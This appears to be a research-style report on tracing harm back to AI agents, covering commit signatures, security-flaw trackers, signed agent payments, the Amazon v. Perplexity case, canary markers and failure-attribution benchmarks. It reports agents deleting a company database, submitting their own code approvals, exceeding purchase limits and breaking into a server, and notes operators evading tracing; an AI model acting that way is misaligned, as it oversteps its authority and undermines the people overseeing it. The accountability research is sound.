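Most studies of coding agents use commits and pull requests because these are public. Ghaleb's data come from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which collected 932,791 pull requests by five agents. For 33,596 of them, from more popular projects, AIDev includes the code changes, comments, a timeline of events, and the reviews with the accounts that made them. It contains no session logs, so researchers usually can't see what the user asked for or what the agent tried first. Robbes and colleagues note that Codex puts a link to its log in the pull request, but outsiders can't open it.

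*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 session logs and the commits they led to. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves the logs and works out which committed lines came from the agent. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, and in 33.9% the agent and the person both contributed. In the remaining 25.0% the person wrote every committed line, and the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code or running Git.

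A co-author trailer doesn't show how much of a change the agent wrote, which matters if investigators want to know who wrote the faulty line. If a person writes all the code and asks an agent to commit it, the agent may add its usual trailer and appear as co-author of code it didn't write.

Even with session logs, Baumann and colleagues could match sessions to committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases, because one session can lead to several commits and several sessions can contribute to a single commit. Their sample is also unusual, since the developers chose to publish their logs and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

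Much of what an agent does never reaches a commit. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits. More than 45% of their tool calls were shell commands, which leave no trace in the repository unless they change a file that someone then commits. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was also a shell command, and it would not have appeared in the company's commits.

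Commits also omit mistakes that an agent fixes before committing. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied a program written entirely by Claude. In 15 of the 105 code-writing episodes with usable transcripts, tests exposed an error that Claude fixed before committing, so the repository contains only the corrected version. An investigator who relied on the commits would underestimate how often an agent made a certain kind of mistake.

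A trailer also does not show who edited the agent's work before the commit or who approved it afterwards. At Bashi AI, 263 changes entered the main code between 3 and 16 October, excluding automatic updates. Manji found that the only approval for 71 of them had been submitted by an agent session. Of those 71, 57 carried marks correctly showing that an agent had helped an engineer prepare the change, but the marks did not show that an agent had also submitted the approval.

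## Tracing security flaws back to agent-written commits

The Vibe Security Radar is a public tracker that uses commits to link published security flaws to the AI tools that helped introduce them. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab, founded it in May 2025. Its name comes from "vibe coding", which means having an AI model write software and barely reading the result.

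### From a published flaw to an agent's signature

The Radar starts with security advisories, public notices that describe a flaw and the software it affects. Many give the flaw a CVE number, an identifier from a shared public catalogue. The Radar's software then looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. It first follows links in the advisory databases, then searches GitHub for commits that mention the CVE number.

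It then works backwards from the fix, which usually removes or rewrites some faulty lines. An AI model first picks out the relevant files, so that unrelated edits in the same fix don't add false leads. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Running it on the version just before the fix gives a list of commits that may have introduced the flaw.

The software checks each of these commits for the marks of 40 AI tools, such as co-author trailers, bots' email addresses and set phrases in commit messages. If it finds a mark, an AI model uses an analysis of the fix to judge whether the marked commit caused the flaw. The Radar drops the case if the model judges every marked commit unrelated or unlikely to be the cause.

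In a typical case on its dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* links Claude Code to a flaw in OpenClaw, the software that the matplotlib agent apparently ran on. OpenClaw kept a list of people allowed to message it through the chat service Feishu, but it accepted either a matching ID or a matching display name. Feishu users can change their display names, so an attacker could get in by using an approved person's ID as a display name.

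### How many flaws the Radar has found

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, bringing the total since May 2025 to 74. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of these as critical and 25 as high severity. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates the total of 74 to 20 March, so the March figure doesn't cover the whole month. By 24 March the dashboard listed 78 cases.

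The monthly figures count flaws by the date they became public, not the date agents wrote the code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted no more than 422 advisories in GitHub's reviewed collection in any month of 2025, but at least 1,366 in every month from March to July 2026. Some of the Radar's increase may therefore come from this growth in advisories, and some may come from more developers using tools that sign their commits.

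The Radar can trace the code behind an advisory only if there is a fix to start from. Of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned by 24 March, about 11,200 (24%) had one. The 78 cases are 0.17% of all the advisories scanned and about 0.7% of those with a fix.

Zhao told The Register that the count is a lower bound. Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public GitHub commits, so if AI tools had caused only 74 of about 50,000 flaws, their code would be far safer than people's. Zhao doesn't find that credible and attributes the low count to "detection blind spots". The count is clearly a minimum, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. The Radar could not have found an agent's flaw without a fix, so the fairer figure is 0.7%, the share among flaws with fixes. Many flaws disclosed in 2025 and early 2026 were also older than Claude Code, whereas the 4% describes recent commits.

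Zhao estimates the true number at five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. This estimate relies heavily on projects like OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories. Zhao believes agents wrote much of its code, but its developers had removed most of the marks, so the Radar could confirm only about 20 cases. The true number for OpenClaw would be 15 times the count if agents introduced all 300 flaws, and five times the count if they introduced a third of them.

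OpenClaw is also unusual. It accounted for about a quarter of the Radar's confirmed cases in March, and by September Segal and colleagues had counted 629 reviewed advisories for it, more than for any other project. A multiplier taken from OpenClaw may be badly wrong for projects whose developers leave trailers in place. It's also unclear whether Zhao's range includes flaws with no known fix. If it doesn't, the true number could be higher.

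### Why Claude Code leads the count

The Register's breakdown for March links 27 of the 35 cases to Claude Code, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin, and one each to Aether and Cursor. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code leads mostly because it "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Users can turn Claude Code's signature off, though, so it isn't always present. Claude Code is also very widely used, so it would probably have a high count even if every tool left signatures equally often.

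An invented example shows how much signing alone can distort the comparison. Two tools each introduce 500 flaws in a year. Investigators find a fix for 24% of them and trace every fix to the right commit.

| Invented figures | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws introduced | 500 | 500 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 120 | 120 |
| Share of commits signed | 90% | 10% |
| Flaws the tracker counts | 108 | 12 |

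Tool A appears nine times as harmful as tool B, although they did equal harm. Investigators could correct for this by dividing each tool's count by its signing rate, which gives 120 flaws for both. But they would need to know the rates. If they thought tool B signed only 5% of its commits, they would estimate 240 flaws and conclude that it was twice as harmful as tool A. If tool B's maker turned signing on by default and its rate rose to 90%, its count would rise from 12 to 108 even though its code was no different.

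The Radar's counts therefore can't show which tool writes the safest code. Even with perfect signing, a fair comparison would need to account for how much code each tool wrote and what kind of software it went into.

### Finding the commit that introduced the flaw

The line-tracing method is called SZZ, after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It makes many mistakes. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested it on 200 fixes to Linux, whose developers often record which commit introduced a bug. On average, 49% of the commits SZZ identified for a fix had introduced the bug, and it found 60% of the commits that had.

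SZZ can't trace a fix that only adds lines, because there are no old lines to follow back. This is a serious gap for security, where a flaw is often a missing check and the fix adds it. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.47% of the fixes in a large set of Linux bugs only add lines. In a further 7.20% of cases, the bug came from a different file than the fix. `git blame` therefore can't reach nearly a quarter of the commits that introduced these bugs.

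When there are lines to trace, the last commit to change them may not have introduced the flaw. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces a flaw in Apache Syncope, a program for managing user accounts. Syncope kept a list of fields that nobody should be able to search by, but the list omitted users' security answers. An attacker could work out an answer by searching for guesses and seeing which ones matched. The fix added the missing fields to the list.

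The flaw dated from the commit that created that list without the security answers. A later commit expanded the list from two fields to five, and the last one to change it before the fix removed an unrelated field, `realm`. If an agent had signed the commit that removed `realm`, a method that stopped at the last change would have attributed someone else's omission to the agent. Conversely, if a person reformats an agent's faulty line, `git blame` shows the person's commit, which has no agent mark.

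Cao and colleagues built a system that uses several AI agents to follow a line back through such changes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 on flaws in C and C++ programs, and 0.58 and 0.38 on two sets of Java flaws. The original SZZ scored 0.68, 0.57 and 0.13 on the same sets. AI agents can improve the tracing considerably, but they still make many errors on the hardest set.

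Risse and Böhme got better results on Linux by giving an agent the history of every file in the fix and letting it search for the source of the flaw. On 100 recent fixes, it named the right commit 87 times. It usually searched the earlier commits for a short piece of text from the fix. In one case the fix added three lines and removed none, so SZZ had nothing to trace. The agent searched for a function name from the fix's commit message and found the commit that had introduced the function.

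Four of the 13 errors occurred because the bug came from a file that the fix didn't touch. In three, the agent confused a later change with the original mistake, and in two it chose a commit very close to the right one. In three more, the developers' record may be wrong. The researchers couldn't explain the last error.

The most accurate version cost about $0.38 per fix. At that rate, tracing all of the roughly 11,200 fixes in the Radar's March snapshot would cost about $4,300, which is not much of an obstacle to better tracing. Lower accuracy on projects other than Linux may be a bigger obstacle, since the agent's F1 fell from 0.81 on the main set of Linux fixes to 0.65 on a set from Apache projects.

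*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) works forward from commits, so it doesn't have to guess which one introduced a problem. It starts with commits that five AI tools had marked in more than 6,000 repositories, runs automatic code checkers on the code just before and after each commit, then looks for the new problems in the latest version of the project. This method still depends on the marks, and a checker's warning is weaker evidence of harm than a published flaw.

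### What the signature and the AI check can establish

Even if the tracing finds the right commit and the commit carries an agent's signature, the agent may not have written the faulty line, because an agent can also sign a commit whose code a person wrote.

Even if the agent wrote the line, the signature doesn't show why. In the OpenClaw case, a developer might have asked for people to be recognised by display name because names are easier to read than IDs, or the agent might have made that choice itself. The session log, if it survives, could show which happened.

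The AI model that checks causes can remove false cases but can't recover missed ones, because it reviews only commits with an agent's mark. If `git blame` wrongly identifies an unmarked commit as the cause, the model doesn't search for the agent's commit that actually caused the flaw. The model may also reject a commit that did cause a flaw. Both errors lower the count, while wrongly accepting a commit raises it.

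It's hard to know how often any of this happens. The Vibe Security Radar's method page says Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite does the checking and warns that this lightweight model may misjudge borderline cases. But the dashboard credits GPT-5.4 High with verifying all ten recent cases it lists. GPT-5.4 is probably the better judge, but neither page gives an error rate. Georgia Tech could estimate one by asking the developers of affected projects to review a random sample of cases. To estimate how many cases the Radar misses, Georgia Tech would also need to examine flaws traced to unmarked commits.

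Zhao's team plans to recognise AI-written code from its style, including how it names variables and handles errors. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) has already tried a similar approach, using a detector to label more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs as human or AI. It found that some types of flaw were unusually common in the code it labelled as AI. Using a detector avoids the bias from unequal signing but introduces the detector's own errors. *AI Code in the Wild* describes its detector as highly precise, but when the detectors that Horikawa and colleagues tested flagged a commit as an agent's, they were wrong about two times in three. That error rate would make it very hard to tell whether agents or people had introduced a particular type of flaw.

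### Agents' marks on security fixes

Segal and colleagues studied whether agents were involved in repairing security flaws. They collected 35,774 reviewed advisories from GitHub on 23 September 2026, searched the histories of 7,643 related repositories for signs of agents, and matched the results against the commits the advisories cited. They found that 469 advisories cited a commit with some sign of an agent.

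In 448 of these advisories, the commit's message or author field credited an AI tool. In the other 21, the cited commit only added an instruction or configuration file for an agent, which is much weaker evidence that an agent helped with the fix. Segal and colleagues say attribution is scattered across trailers, bot accounts, pull requests and files. Almost all of their direct evidence came from commit messages, and bot accounts identified an agent in only four advisories.

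Names also caused errors. The first search found 498 advisories, but a hand check removed 29 because the only evidence of an agent was a human co-author named Devin. One person accounted for 28 of these. Only three advisories credited the Devin agent, so without the hand check its count would have been more than ten times the correct number.

Claude appeared in 306 of the 448 directly credited advisories, or 68%, followed by Copilot with 57 and Cursor with 42. Claude Code accounted for 77% of the flaws in the Radar's March figures. The two studies cover different months and projects, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But Claude leads among repairs as well as flaws, as one would expect of a popular tool that signs its work. This weakens any argument that the Radar's ranking shows Claude's code to be unusually unsafe.

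The share of advisories citing a commit with some sign of an agent also rose, from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% each month from July to September. This makes advisories easier to misread, because an agent's name in the cited commit doesn't mean that the agent introduced the flaw. The commit is usually the fix, though it may be a related test or release. Treating every agent named in an advisory as the culprit would mostly blame agents for flaws they had helped fix.

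## Labelled payments, labelled web requests and tracing an agent to its operator

Payment companies are building marks that are harder to forge than a co-author trailer, because somebody has to bear the loss when a customer denies a purchase. Under their new rules, the customer, the agent and the shop can each digitally sign part of the purchase. Each signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed the text and whether the text has changed since.

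### What each party signs

Google's AP2 protocol covers purchases made by AI agents. Under version 0.2 of its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the shop signs the checkout, which lists what the agent is about to buy. The agent responds with two signed permissions, called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these goods, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its text that would change if the checkout were altered. The shop and the payment processor then return receipts.

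If the customer is present, they see the final order and sign both mandates. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance that include the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with the customer's limits. The screen where the customer approves the order or the limits must run ordinary code rather than a language model, because AP2's designers treat the agent as a potential attacker.

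Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft standard, has a similar structure with one more layer. The company that issues the payment credential first signs a statement, valid for about a year, linking the customer's device to the card. The customer's limits are valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's final signatures for about five minutes. The payment network receives the final payment details and the shop receives the final order, so neither has to see everything.

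### What the shop's website sees

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay label an agent's visits to a shop's website, including visits that end without a purchase. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how this works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Websites have traditionally recognised agents by their network address and the name their software gives, but anyone can fake these. Under the new protocols, an agent must register a public key in a directory that Visa or Mastercard runs. It then signs its requests and adds a tag showing whether it is browsing or paying. Each signature has an expiry time and contains a number that the agent uses only once, which lets Cloudflare reject copies of old requests.

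VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the shop also learns whether the customer already has an account there, and may receive payment details. According to PayPal, the first version of AP2 also labelled payments for card issuers, to show that an agent had taken part and whether the customer was present.

A valid signature is good evidence that a registered agent, or at least someone with its key, sent the request, but much weaker evidence of what the agent ordered. In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature covers the site's address and the page's path, but not the goods, and stays valid for an hour. Settling a dispute about the order would require something like AP2's mandates.

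### An invented dispute over a coffee grinder

The following case is invented. On 2 November 2026, Lee Okafor asks a shopping agent to buy an electric coffee grinder from a shop called Beanhouse for no more than $150. Okafor approves the limits on a phone and goes to work. The agent buys a grinder for $139. The parcel contains a hand-cranked one, so Okafor asks the bank to reverse the payment.

To find out whether Okafor authorised the purchase, the bank would check that the signature on the limits is valid and that the limits name the agent's key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to Okafor's key gave this agent permission to buy. AP2 also lets approved agent companies sign in place of the customer. If one had done so here, the bank would be relying on that company to have obtained Okafor's consent.

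The bank would then compare the agent's final mandates with the limits and find that the price and shop are both allowed. To check whether Beanhouse changed the order, the bank would recalculate the hash of the signed checkout, compare it with the hash in the mandates, and confirm that the receipts refer to those same mandates. If everything matches, the checkout is the one the agent accepted, and Beanhouse could not have swapped in a different list afterwards. Finally, the bank would compare the type of grinder in each record.

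| Type in Okafor's signed limits | Type in the shop's signed checkout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Electric | Electric | The shop sent the wrong item |
| Electric | Hand-cranked | The agent exceeded its limits, and the shop accepted the order anyway |
| Not stated | Hand-cranked | The limits left out something Okafor wanted |

If the limits don't state a type, the signed records can't show whose mistake it was, because under AP2 the agent writes the limits and the customer approves them. The agent may have dropped the word "electric", or Okafor may never have typed it. Only the session log would show which, although Okafor had a chance to notice the omission before signing.

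Even if the limits included the word, software might not have enforced it. Under Verifiable Intent, software checks the amount and the merchant, but a product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. The agent could therefore buy the wrong kind of grinder without failing an automatic check.

AP2's rules forbid an agent from presenting the same limits again unless it has received a rejection, but the agent might break this rule. If Okafor had approved two shops and the agent bought a grinder from each, both shops could hold records that looked valid. Someone would have to compare the two payments to find the double purchase.

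The records also have to last until the dispute. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how a bank would obtain them, and neither standard specifies how to resolve disputes. In AP2, the bank would have to get the checkout mandate from the agent or the shop, either of which might be at fault. Neither could alter text the other had signed without being detected, but either could fail to produce the mandate.

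### An older rule for trading algorithms

European securities law has required a label for automated decisions since January 2018. Under the rules known as MiFID II, an investment firm that reports a trade must separately identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. Trading venues keep both details in their records of orders. The firm chooses the code that identifies each algorithm, but must use it consistently and give each algorithm a different one.

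Supervisors can use these codes to collect the trades an algorithm made on different exchanges and check whether it alone produced a suspicious pattern. They can also require the firm to describe the algorithm's strategy, trading limits and controls. However, they depend on the firm to have applied the codes correctly.

Separate fields for the decision and its execution would also be useful for AI agents. At Bashi AI, they could have distinguished the approvals that Manji decided on from those that an agent session decided on, if someone had filled them in honestly. The algorithm code would be less informative for agents. A trading program follows a fairly stable strategy, but a general-purpose agent may do something quite different each time its user gives it new instructions, so investigators would need to know the instructions as well as which agent acted.

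### Amazon v. Perplexity

Labels only help to trace agents that carry them. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a short text that identifies software to a website. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

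Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of pages that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued over an AI assistant that used customers' accounts, arguing that it couldn't tell the assistant's activity from a customer's. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon's refusal to allow access probably mattered more than its customers' permission.

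Perplexity appealed. According to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), the company argues that its agent acts no differently from a person visiting the shop with a browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the appeals court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

The appeals court sided with Perplexity on 4 August because the requests to Amazon came from the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then sends the request to Amazon. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon and that the assistant was a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken the intrusion law. In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the court rejected a further request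 from Amazon and left that decision in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The court did not decide that agents may stay anonymous everywhere. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and noted that Amazon could still enforce its terms as a private contract. Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Any evidence that those servers had contacted Amazon directly could matter a great deal, because the August ruling relied on the premise that they had not.

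Amazon is right that the missing label makes attribution harder. If a customer denies placing an order, Amazon's log would show a request from the customer's browser and account, whether the customer or the assistant chose the goods. Perplexity might be able to tell which of them did if it kept the screenshots and instructions. The ruling treats the customer as the one accessing the site, but that is a legal conclusion and doesn't mean the customer chose the goods.

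Amazon wants agents to be labelled partly so that it can keep them out. Its reason is commercial, as it has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A company that labels its agent honestly may lose access to the largest shops, which it might have kept by leaving the agent unlabelled, so voluntary labels will probably be least common where shops are most hostile to agents.

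Amazon now has the same dispute with Meta. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant cannot see passwords. Amazon evidently had some way of recognising Muse without a label, so an unlabelled agent can sometimes be told apart from a person.

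### Tracing an unlabelled agent with a planted marker

An investigator may also be able to trace an unlabelled agent through the company that hosts its model. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker they call a canary in something the agent is about to read. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the marker should appear in the hosting company's log alongside an account.

Suppose an agent is harassing a company's support staff. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, replies to the agent with a message that includes the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 and notes the time. The investigator sends the code and a narrow time window to each company that might host the model. Each company searches its sessions from that window for the code. If one finds it, that company can identify the account and warn or suspend its holder, or release the details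 through a legal process. The investigator never sees unrelated customers' sessions.

A watermark, which is a hidden pattern in a model's output, can at best show which model wrote a text, and a very large number of customers may use that model. The planted marker leads to an account because it enters the model with the agent's input.

In the researchers' tests, a plain text search found every code that had reached the model in conversations and hacking exercises. But a code may not reach the model intact. For example, speech software may mishear it, or the agent's software may omit it when summarising a page. The researchers therefore also tried markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. Many sessions share any one of these properties, so the investigator plants several chosen at random, and the hosting company looks for sessions that contain enough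 of them.

Chocron and colleagues tested these combinations on artificial conversations, real web pages, and an agent attempting 15 hacking exercises. They trained classifiers to recognise the properties and compared marked with unmarked material. The results are for combinations of five properties, and the operator did not try to avoid tracing.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
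|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low false-match rate can produce many wrong matches. Suppose 10,000 conversations are active during the time window and one belongs to the agent. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the search would return about 150 unrelated conversations, probably along with the right one. Planting nine properties and requiring six for a match lowers the false-match rate to 0.2%, or about 20 unrelated conversations, but the search then finds only 79% of marked ones. The hosting company can use this kind of marker to get a list of conversations to review, but it would be reckless to suspend an account on one such match alone. A match on a long random code would be strong evidence.

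The experiments may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifiers more text. The false-match rate for hacking exercises was measured on only 150 unmarked sessions. When the researchers simulated operators who tried to avoid tracing, the share of conversations found at the setting in the table fell to 19% in the worst case, though the share fell much less for web pages. The researchers also ran the searches on their own data, so the results don't show how well a search would work in a hosting company's live logs.

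The method works only if the hosting company still has its logs when the request arrives, agrees to search them, and reports the result honestly. The investigator may not know which company to ask, so a single refusal could leave the agent untraced even if every other company cooperates. If the operator runs the model on their own computers, there is no hosting company to ask.

The investigator also has to get the agent to read the marker. This is easy if the agent answers messages, but otherwise the investigator must guess where it will go next. An agent that has already stopped won't read a new marker, but any text it read earlier can serve as one if the text is long enough and no other session contained it during the time window. For instance, a victim's server may have already sent the agent a unique error message. Hugging Face might have been able to use such text to identify whose agent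 had broken in, if OpenAI had been able to search its transcripts for it.

A match may still not identify the operator. An agent's user may reach the model through another company's software, and the account may belong to that company. The PocketOS agent, for example, ran in Cursor on an Anthropic model, so a search of Anthropic's logs might have led to Cursor instead of PocketOS. Cursor would then have had to find the customer in its own records. Someone may also have stolen the account, in which case the agent's instructions in the matching session may show who was using the account and whether they had asked for the harm.

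## Experiments on finding the harmful step and explaining it

An investigator with a complete session log still has to find the step that led to the harm, which may come long before any visible damage, and then learn why the agent took it. Researchers have mostly studied these tasks separately. They study the search with benchmarks in which an AI model, called the judge, reads the log of a failed run and names the step at fault. In the most detailed attempt to explain agents' actions, Anthropic re-ran its models from chosen points in the transcripts of its own incidents.

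### Judges that read the whole log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer a question. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The decisive error can come before the harmful action. In the invented case of the deleted customer table, the harmful action is the deletion command, but the decisive error could be an earlier step where the agent should have checked which database it was using.

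The experts spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, which they then settled by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent that made the mistake, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors. The incident transcripts that Anthropic studied most closely are at least ten times as long.

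Results improved a good deal in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% in identifying the decisive step on Who&When, ahead of seven other methods. Its judge first maps which steps use the results of earlier ones, then lists suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and picks the decisive one. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the two lists at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The method traced the wrong count back to step 16.

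The improvement came more from the method than from newer models. When the same model, GLM-5.2, simply read the whole log, it found 17.9% of the steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also finds that accuracy doesn't rise steadily with model size. Log length is still a problem. *FALAT* (2026) reports 46.0% accuracy in finding steps in short, automatically generated logs and 29.1% in longer logs from a hand-built system.

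Scores for the exact step overstate the practical gain, though, because an investigator who would read the neighbouring steps anyway would gain little from the new method. GLM-5.2 came within three steps of the decisive error 71.7% of the time with that method, against 68.5% when it read the whole log.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed, so they know where the error is without asking experts. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time and, in systems with several agents, the responsible agent 85.4% of the time.

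However, inserted errors can be easier to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scored each step by its words, without seeing the task or the rest of the log. It found all the faulty steps in one of the benchmark's agent systems and 95% in another, using only the agents' reasoning. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs, so always picking the last step with reasoning would find the error almost every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, was right 58.8% of the time.

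Judges trained on that system's labels scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Untrained judges lost at most nine points. Deng and colleagues didn't train their judge on the labels, so this shortcut probably doesn't explain their result.

On AFTraj, a benchmark that includes both inserted and natural errors, a similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A method can therefore do well on inserted errors and still be poor at finding the mistakes agents make by themselves. Real incidents involve natural mistakes, so the 52.7% on Who&When is probably a better guide to what an investigator could expect than the 80.3% on Who&When Pro.

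Humans have to label natural failures, and experts don't always agree on the labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports agreement between its annotators of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites doubts raised in other studies about whether a failure usually has one correct step. It also warns that judges can score well by learning where in a log the labelled step tends to be.

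### Testing a diagnosis by re-running the agent

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a judge who only reads a log can't tell the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent's situation at the relevant point, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue.

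*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses re-runs of this kind to score judges. Its agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. After a failure, the judge names a step and one replacement action. Software restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also runs five continuations with the agent's original action, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

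In one 44-step run, the agent failed because it had not sent a customer a complete email about compensation. Seven judges rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five using its original email, for a score of +80 points. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its success from none to three in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which lowered success from three in five to none. Changing either step 34 or step 43 could rescue the run, so a benchmark that accepted only one of them would have marked a useful diagnosis wrong.

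Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 judges across 62 failures, at +51.3 points. The differences between judges were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that none of them could repair. Agreement with other judges predicted success poorly. GPT-6 Astra chose the most commonly chosen step in 87% of cases, more often than any other judge, but ranked eighth at repairing the failures.

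Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair also doesn't prove that the judge found the original cause. A better email near the end may make up for something the agent overlooked much earlier.

### Tracing one part of an action

Investigators often want to know where a particular part of an action came from. Suppose a customer-service agent cancels a flight reservation. The policy that governed the cancellation came from a rule in the agent's instructions, while the reservation number came from the customer's message.

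In September 2026, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues published a benchmark for such questions in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. It contains 1,396 questions about simulated interactions, including customer-service conversations and tests in which agents meet hostile instructions. Each question has one labelled source and usually several later steps that carried the information from that source to the action.

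Their method doesn't need access to the model that acted. Three small, openly available models read the log and compare the real action with an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as going ahead without that reservation number. The software calculates how strongly each earlier step affects each model's preference between the two actions, then gives extra weight to steps whose wording resembles the question. If all three models rank the same step first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another small model chooses among their leading candidates.

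On 1,041 questions set aside for testing, this system found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the six models that Liu and colleagues asked directly, scored 60.4%. Much stronger models existed by September, so this comparison doesn't show that the small models beat the best available judge. The overall scores also average over large differences between types of question.

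| Question about the action | New method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led the agent to act unsafely? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the new method gets the origin of a value wrong, it usually picks a later mention. In one case, an agent found the postcode 77242 in a customer's order history at step 12 and used it again at step 17, and the method identified step 17 as the origin. Someone investigating a parcel sent to the wrong address would learn where the agent had repeated the error, but not where it came from.

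Some of the labels are also debatable. For 17.6% of them, at least one reviewer flagged another source as plausible, and the reviewers then had to agree on an answer.

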